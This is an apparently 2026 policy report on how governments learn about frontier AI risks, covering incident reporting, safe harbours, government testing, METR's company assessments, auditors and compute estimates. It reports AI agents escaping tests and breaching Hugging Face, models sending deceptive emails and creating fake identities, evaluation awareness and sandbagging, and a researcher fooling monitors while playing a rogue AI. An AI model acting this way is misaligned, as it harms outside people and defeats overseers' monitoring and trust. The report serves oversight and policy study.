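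In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, though some accounts already call this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January.

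A request from the AI Office carries more weight than a letter from a politician because the Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers. Representative Casar had no such power when OpenAI left the two employees' warnings about monitoring out of its reply to him.

### When officials need the facts to get the facts

The EU's case may depend on an exemption in the AI Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

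The AI Office would have a good case that the Act covers the Hugging Face breach if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time and its agents did the damage. If the unreleased model did it, OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't apply. OpenAI's logs should record which agents did what, but the office may need to establish its authority before it can compel the company to produce them.

A company that never releases its best model may never owe the EU a report about it, even if thousands of staff and agents use it every day. Kwon and Casper identified the same circular problem in a US bill, and it gets worse as companies keep more models in-house.

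Legislators can start the duty earlier. SB 53 applies once a developer begins training a large enough model, and Illinois's law explicitly includes development, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use also help, although a developer can specify another reasonable schedule. Officials can see from these summaries that a company has considered the danger, but they don't get the test results.

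Another approach lets officials question a whole industry without first proving that a particular model is covered. The Defense Production Act gave the Commerce Department roughly this power in 2023. That year's executive order also required companies to report large clusters, which was useful for the same reason. A cluster that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second, running at a realistic 40% of its maximum, performs 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If officials know that a company owns such a cluster, they know the company could train a model above California's threshold in about a month, even if it has announced nothing.

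Outside facts like these would also help officials check what companies say about themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaigners and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the EU's most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

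No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI agent that escapes from a test, but the Trump administration has asked them to. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm.

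Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The officials warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But according to the White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15. Trump has described the September accord with AI companies as "morally binding", which is not a legal term.

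The demand therefore seems to be backed by political pressure rather than by a statute or a fine. That pressure may be considerable, because AI companies want government contracts and favourable policies. It is also less predictable than a law, because a company can't look up which incidents count or what happens if it reports late, and the administration could treat friends and critics differently. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing a reporting process that may answer some of these questions. The Force gave itself 120 days from its first meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

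On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance that defines an incident much more broadly than the state laws do. Hoefer explains that the definition covers any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify. The agencies also ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. The federal definition fits the incidents of 2026, but companies have no federal duty to report them. California does require reports, though none of these incidents has clearly triggered that requirement.

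The public might not hear about the reports. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the final version of the White House's unpublished testing framework included no process for public incident reporting. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it would also override state laws in three areas. If incident reporting were one of them, companies could deal with a single authority and deadline, but a weak federal definition might replace stronger state ones.

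### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, points out that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Its brief makes seven recommendations for closing the gaps.

It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Together, these changes would cover the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to argue about deception or deaths. They would also cover an escape that a company stops before the agents reach anyone else, which officials may never hear about today.

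The brief would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. GovAI says the voluntary investigations so far, such as METR's, were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. A company that commissions its own investigator can decide which staff, logs and models the investigator sees.

GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Five days before OpenAI publicly said whose agent had attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an AI agent. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI and outside researchers still disagree about what the agents tried to do, and complete logs from both sides might resolve the disagreement.

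After an incident, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they carried out the plan. The lessons would also be shared with other companies, which the EU rules don't routinely require. Finally, GovAI suggests a trial of safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

The case for reporting near misses is strongest where serious accidents are rare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have led to harm but did not. Ten escapes that staff stopped in time can reveal the same faulty safeguard as one that ended in disaster. American aviation has collected near-miss reports since 1976. Pilots and other staff send them confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them and cannot punish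 anyone. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year.

Near-miss reports reveal patterns more quickly in aviation than in AI, because thousands of pilots fly similar planes on similar routes, while a handful of AI companies keep changing their models. A weakness that appeared in five reports may be gone from the next model, or just much harder to notice. The reports are still worth having, but officials should be careful about treating a drop in reports as proof that models are getting safer.

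### Cost, overload and leaks

Companies object that mandatory reporting would be expensive. Storing logs is probably a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but working out what thousands of agents did can take skilled engineers weeks. The burden would be heavier for a small developer. A sensible rule could require a short notice for most events and reserve full investigations for those that reveal a new danger or a failed safeguard.

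Officials could also receive more reports than they can read. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit. If five companies each reported 20 near misses a week, the office would receive 5,200 reports a year. At half a day each, they would occupy about 12 people full time, more than a quarter of a 40-person unit. Officials could also miss an important report among many trivial ones, and a company that wanted a bad incident overlooked might willingly send a hundred trivial reports with it.

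If every report used a standard form that recorded the model, the safeguard that failed, how far the agent got and how the company noticed, a small team could sort the reports quickly and look for patterns across companies. The narrow definition in SB 53 also avoids overload, but it excludes nearly all the incidents of 2026.

Companies also worry that reports will expose their secrets. A good report on a model's escape may describe an unpatched software flaw, the company's internal network or how to make a model misbehave. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. But hackers could still steal the reports, and a government archive of how frontier models escape would be an attractive target. Officials could ask for the most dangerous details in person,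 or leave them on the company's systems if the company is required to preserve them.

### Leniency for companies that report

A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this is as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a regulator or a court could still use the facts in the report.

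A company's decision to report an incident depends partly on the law's penalties. Suppose an incident would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and fines if it became known, and there is a 30% chance that it will come out if the company says nothing. Reporting costs $20 million. Staying silent carries a 30% chance of paying that amount plus the $1 million fine for not reporting, or $6.3 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent.

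One remedy is a larger fine for failing to report. In this example, the fine would have to exceed about $47 million, which is far above California's limit but well within the EU's for a large company. Another is to make concealment harder by preserving logs and protecting whistleblowers. If the chance of discovery were 96%, even a $1 million fine would be enough. A third is a safe harbour that lowers the cost of reporting. If that cost fell from $20 million to below $6.3 million, the company would do better to report.

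*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports safe harbours because companies are reluctant to disclose information that increases their legal exposure. It also describes a voluntary reporting scheme in which developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The scheme gives companies a financial reason to keep reporting but doesn't excuse any harm they cause.

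A safe harbour could let a reckless company escape responsibility by reporting the harm it caused, even if it had ignored its other safety duties. A company that expected this protection might take more risks, and the people it harmed could lose the right to compensation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) favours liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour.

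American aviation offers a narrower model. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation cannot use it. For frontier AI, legislators could protect companies that promptly report near misses and minor incidents, while leaving them fully liable for serious harm, deliberate violations and anything they tried to conceal.

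Even that would need care, because the same few companies would use the protection repeatedly. If a developer reported its tenth escape through the same faulty safeguard, the report would be welcome, but the failure to fix the safeguard would no longer look accidental. Tying the protection to GovAI's proposal for repair plans would address this. A company would keep its safe harbour for a type of failure only if it had made the repairs it promised after the previous one.

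## Tests, outside assessments and public statistics

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to wait for an accident or rely on the developer's account of one. But it needs access to the model, and neither the United States nor Britain requires companies to provide it before release. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model on the EU market, mainly when written answers have proved inadequate or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Independent assessors depend on companies even more, because they need access to documents and staff as well as models. Researchers can estimate the industry's stock of chips and data centres without anyone's permission, but they learn much less about any particular model.

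### The agreements behind government tests

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in 2024 to let the US government test their models. On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the government had also renegotiated the two older deals. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from across the government can join the tests. Reducing the safeguards matters because a public model might refuse to write an attack program, and officials would then learn little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

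In an executive order on June 2, 2026, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, through a process that may be classified. By early August the officials had a framework, which they showed to leading AI companies but not to the public.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of the rulebook's contents from other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. A company can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it, while the company's employees have limited access. The rulebook reportedly covers closed models, whose weights are not released, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national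 security risk. Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined either condition.

Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so the tests should match the product people will use. By then, however, the company's staff may have worked with the model for months.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government can test those without permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall every copy.

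In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signers ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. Secrecy is easy to justify for details of software flaws and for test questions, because a developer could train a model on the questions. It is much harder to justify for the definition of a covered model or the list of officials who see the results, because Congress needs both to turn the framework into law.

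### How CAISI measured DeepSeek's lag

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The two sides had used different tests. CAISI ran nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. These results show part of the pattern:

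| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Opus on the first two tests, which are widely used, but trailed badly on the others, which CAISI developed. PortBench isn't public, so no developer could have trained a model on its tasks.

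To combine the results, CAISI adapted a technique for scoring school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

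CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, so it isn't a neutral tester. But it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, which stopped it from choosing the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so a badly configured copy of the model is an unlikely explanation for the low scores elsewhere.

The eight-month gap still depends on a judgement about which abilities matter. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 did best in mathematics, where it slightly outscored Opus, so giving mathematics more weight would shrink the gap. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the hacking score is more useful than the average.

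### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI runs a larger testing programme than CAISI, also by voluntary agreement with developers, and the two institutes sometimes work together. In July 2026 they tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model went on sale and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. Officials therefore had a measurement before anyone could download the model, sooner than most of the reporting laws would have produced one.

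In one test, each model tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is that an attacker can run any code on the target's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

The other test, "The Last Ones", was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

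That single success matters more to a defender than the average result, because an attacker can keep trying. But ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would happen, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations.

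Testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so officials learned that its weaker results reflected limited skill rather than refusals.

Tests like these can themselves cause harm. In other cybersecurity tests that July, according to Nolan, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and that it did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. It learned something about the models that a safer test might have missed,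 but some of the harm fell on people outside the test.

### A small agency with a large job

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as director, but he left after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

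By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test results. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. Some critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the move could bring the agency more influence and money.

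A tester close to the president may find it easier to get a warning acted on, while outsiders may find it harder to tell whether a reassuring result is complete. Regular publication would help outsiders judge this. CAISI still publishes some material. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance from the agency. "Uplift" means how much a model improves what a person can do. Guidance on methods is useful, but it doesn't show how a particular model performed.

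### OpenAI's plan for compulsory tests

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

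In a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan argues that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with testing. If five companies each released a major model every two months and CAISI could thoroughly test one model a month, it would finish 12 of 30 evaluations a year, and 60% of the models would go on sale without a full test.

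A company could also make CAISI miss its deadline, for example by supplying the model without the tools needed to run it properly. Congress could prevent this by starting the time limit only when the testers have everything they asked for.

Khan also points out that some of the required measurements don't exist. There is no agreed way to measure how close a company is to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, or how likely humans are to lose control of a model. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop these measures with the companies. It would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws before CAISI was ready, the country could lose California's incident reports and get little in return for several years.

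A test that can't stop a release suits OpenAI commercially. Anthropic has proposed a tougher system, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. But OpenAI's version would still be a big improvement on a voluntary agreement for a government that mainly needs information, because a company that refused a test would be breaking the law. The power to block releases might even make companies less candid, because they would have more to gain from hiding a bad result.

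Compulsory tests before release would still miss models that companies keep for themselves, so the blueprint separately requires regular assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. These would cover powerful internal models, security, and progress in automating AI research, and CAISI would receive the findings. The assessments may be the most valuable part of the proposal for officials because they would take place whether or not a company released anything.

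### When a model recognises a test

Any tester, however well funded, can get misleading results if a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways this can happen. The model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may behave better during a test than it would in real use.

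UK AISI examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 could recognise when it was being tested. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on the model's statements would therefore miss most of the cases in which it recognised a test.

A model that recognises a test may still answer honestly, just as a student may in an exam. Even if a model does hide what it can do, this mainly casts doubt on reassuring results, as in the earlier worked example.

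O'Brien recommends giving testers more time and deeper access, including to a model's internal calculations, which may show signs of awareness even if the model writes nothing about them. Companies could also preserve human-readable reasoning and keep monitoring models after release. These steps all require more cooperation from the developer than a simple test does.

### How METR assessed four companies

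The most in-depth outside assessment of internal models so far is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, the non-profit that OpenAI later asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The report assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as organisations, whereas most earlier evaluations covered a single model at its release.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR ran its own tests, combined the results with system cards and other published research, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR published a joint report on May 19, about two months after the period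 it covered.

METR asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. The evidence on their motives was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

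To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' monitoring. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's private notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately. Current models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that reads this reasoning would probably catch a model that tried the same thing.

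METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them withstand a determined effort to find and shut them down. It expected this to change substantially in the following months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

### What METR conceded to get access

METR has been unusually open about how its dependence on the companies affected this work. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without public notice. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether another joined and left because it disliked the findings. METR could easily fix this by announcing the participants at the start.

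The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR promised to flag a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions, and the public report omits some interesting supporting details without a note. An official can reasonably trust METR's overall conclusion but can't tell from the public report which company had the weakest monitoring. The private reports might show this, and a regulator could ask the companies for them.

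METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. For instance, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to the main question. This is a mild form of the source capture that can affect officials.

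The companies had the right to approve some of METR's earlier evaluations, but not the joint report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR stands by its conclusions, and its finding that the companies' own agents could plausibly go rogue is evidence that it didn't just write what the companies wanted. Pressure to please the companies would be more worrying in a close case, where omitting two or three unflattering details could change a reader's mind.

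The researcher's weeks inside Anthropic came close to what some people call employee-like access. An assessor with this access can use the company's internal systems, read its documents and talk to staff, and so can notice problems that nobody thought to mention. The arrangement began because an Anthropic employee suggested it, and the company could presumably have said no.

Employee-like access makes it harder for a company to show an assessor only what reflects well on it, but the assessor may come to share the staff's outlook and must ask the company for permission to return. Fixed terms would reduce both problems, as would a contract that lets the assessor stay until the work is finished.

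### The auditors the White House wants

Companies will soon have another kind of outside assessor, auditors they hire to monitor model safety. The September 2026 accord is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to the accord, its steps might eventually become law, but it gave no dates for them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories have now agreed to some dates.

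By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

The companies will hire their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards exist. Since each company also writes its own standards, an auditor could find a company fully compliant even if its standards were weaker than a competitor's. An official who wants to compare companies would need a common set of questions, which CAISI could write.

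Each company will also choose its own auditor. METR relies on donors, so a company can punish it only by withdrawing access, but a commercial auditor could lose its fee as well.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much such arrangements can distort an audit. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

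About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant's reading met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

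Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and became more truthful only under the new one. Their behavior depended on who had chosen and paid them, so picking auditors of good character would not have solved the problem. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

AI auditors may be more careful than Gujarat's were, because they have international reputations to protect and journalists watching them. But they also have more room for error. Two competent assessors could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had a motive to deceive, whereas an engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring the chimney again. A biased auditor could resolve each uncertainty in the client's favour without inventing any numbers.

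Some of Gujarat's reforms would transfer easily. AI companies could pay into a shared fund, and CAISI could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the expertise and some may have worked for a company's rivals. But even choosing at random between two or three qualified auditors would stop a company from picking a lenient one. CAISI could also repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. Companies would then have to keep a copy of the exact model the auditor examined, since a later version might give different results.

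### Estimating a training run from public facts

Some measurements need no cooperation from AI companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how much computing power goes into AI models, how many AI chips exist and how large the biggest data centres are.

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, estimating the computation is simple. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta said that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

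6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Anyone can check this answer using the chip time Meta also reported, about 30.8 million hours. Each chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that maximum. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, reasonably close to the first answer. Both methods put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below California's 10²⁶.

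Most leading companies no longer publish such details, so researchers have to rely on outside evidence. Data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Epoch AI studies satellite images and planning documents, and estimates a site's power from the number and size of the fans on its cooling equipment.

Suppose a site has enough cooling for 100 megawatts of computing equipment. An Nvidia H100, the type of chip Meta used for Llama 3.1, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so the site could hold about 71,000. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 41 days. With Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the site would hold fewer, but each is so much faster that the same job would take about 22 days. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so an analyst would also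 look for purchase announcements or delivery records.

Estimates of the total number of chips start from company accounts. If a manufacturer reported $30 billion in sales of AI chips and the average price was $30,000, it sold about a million. If the average was $40,000, it sold 750,000. The price is a guess, but the revenue is fairly dependable because a listed company can face prosecution for lying to investors about its sales. Lawmakers created this reporting duty for a different purpose, but officials benefit from it too.

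### What a count of chips leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of a data centre's computing power wouldn't show how it was used. A company might train one large model there, run hundreds of small experiments or answer customers' questions. The owner may also rent the site to someone else, and a developer can spread one training run across several sites.

The amount of computation is also a poor guide to what a model can do, because training quickly becomes more efficient. If two companies each used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the one with better methods could have a far more capable model. Photographs of a data center's cooling system don't show whether a model there can hack a bank, hides its reasoning or has ever escaped from a test.

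These estimates also work better for a new American site, with public permits and local news coverage, than for an older building in a country that publishes little. A government worried about being watched could hide the cooling equipment under a roof.

Still, public data can help a regulator decide which companies to question, such as one that reports no large training runs but occupies a 100-megawatt site.

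## Staff impressions and measurements of the same thing

On a few questions about AI, researchers have both impressions from people close to the work and measurements of the same thing. Officials can use these cases to learn which impressions to trust. The most careful comparison involves programmers, who were well placed to notice whether AI was saving them time.

### Programmers who felt faster

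*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment for which METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and when AI was allowed, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

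| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| The developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but it had increased the time to 119.

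The developers' forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is much harder to observe because a developer does each task only once. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken that as a sign that they were working faster.

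Because the study had only 16 developers, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers believed in. The result also applied to experts working on large, mature projects they knew well, using models much weaker than today's. It is outdated as a measurement of AI but is still good evidence about how people judge their own productivity.

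### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. With it, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both results were compatible with no effect.

METR considers this very weak evidence of how much had changed, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they struggled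 to say how long a task had taken.

The first trial had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

Holding back tasks from a trial can greatly reduce the time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back four of the tasks where AI helps, the measured time falls from 12 hours to 11, a saving of only 8%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), used assumptions chosen to favour AI and estimated a speed-up of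 about 20%.

People who refuse paid work rather than give up a tool clearly value it, whatever they write on a questionnaire. But they may value it because it makes the work more pleasant, so their refusal doesn't show how much time the tool saves.

Workers have since reported larger gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

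METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Using a fixed task avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks, but the pilot only compares one model with another, on one task.

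### Asking staff whether AI could replace a colleague

Anthropic has used staff judgements for a more consequential purpose, deciding whether a model is close to automating AI research. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven employees chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

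METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have nudged them towards lower-risk answers, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure. Anthropic also told respondents that the survey was a main input to its decision, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

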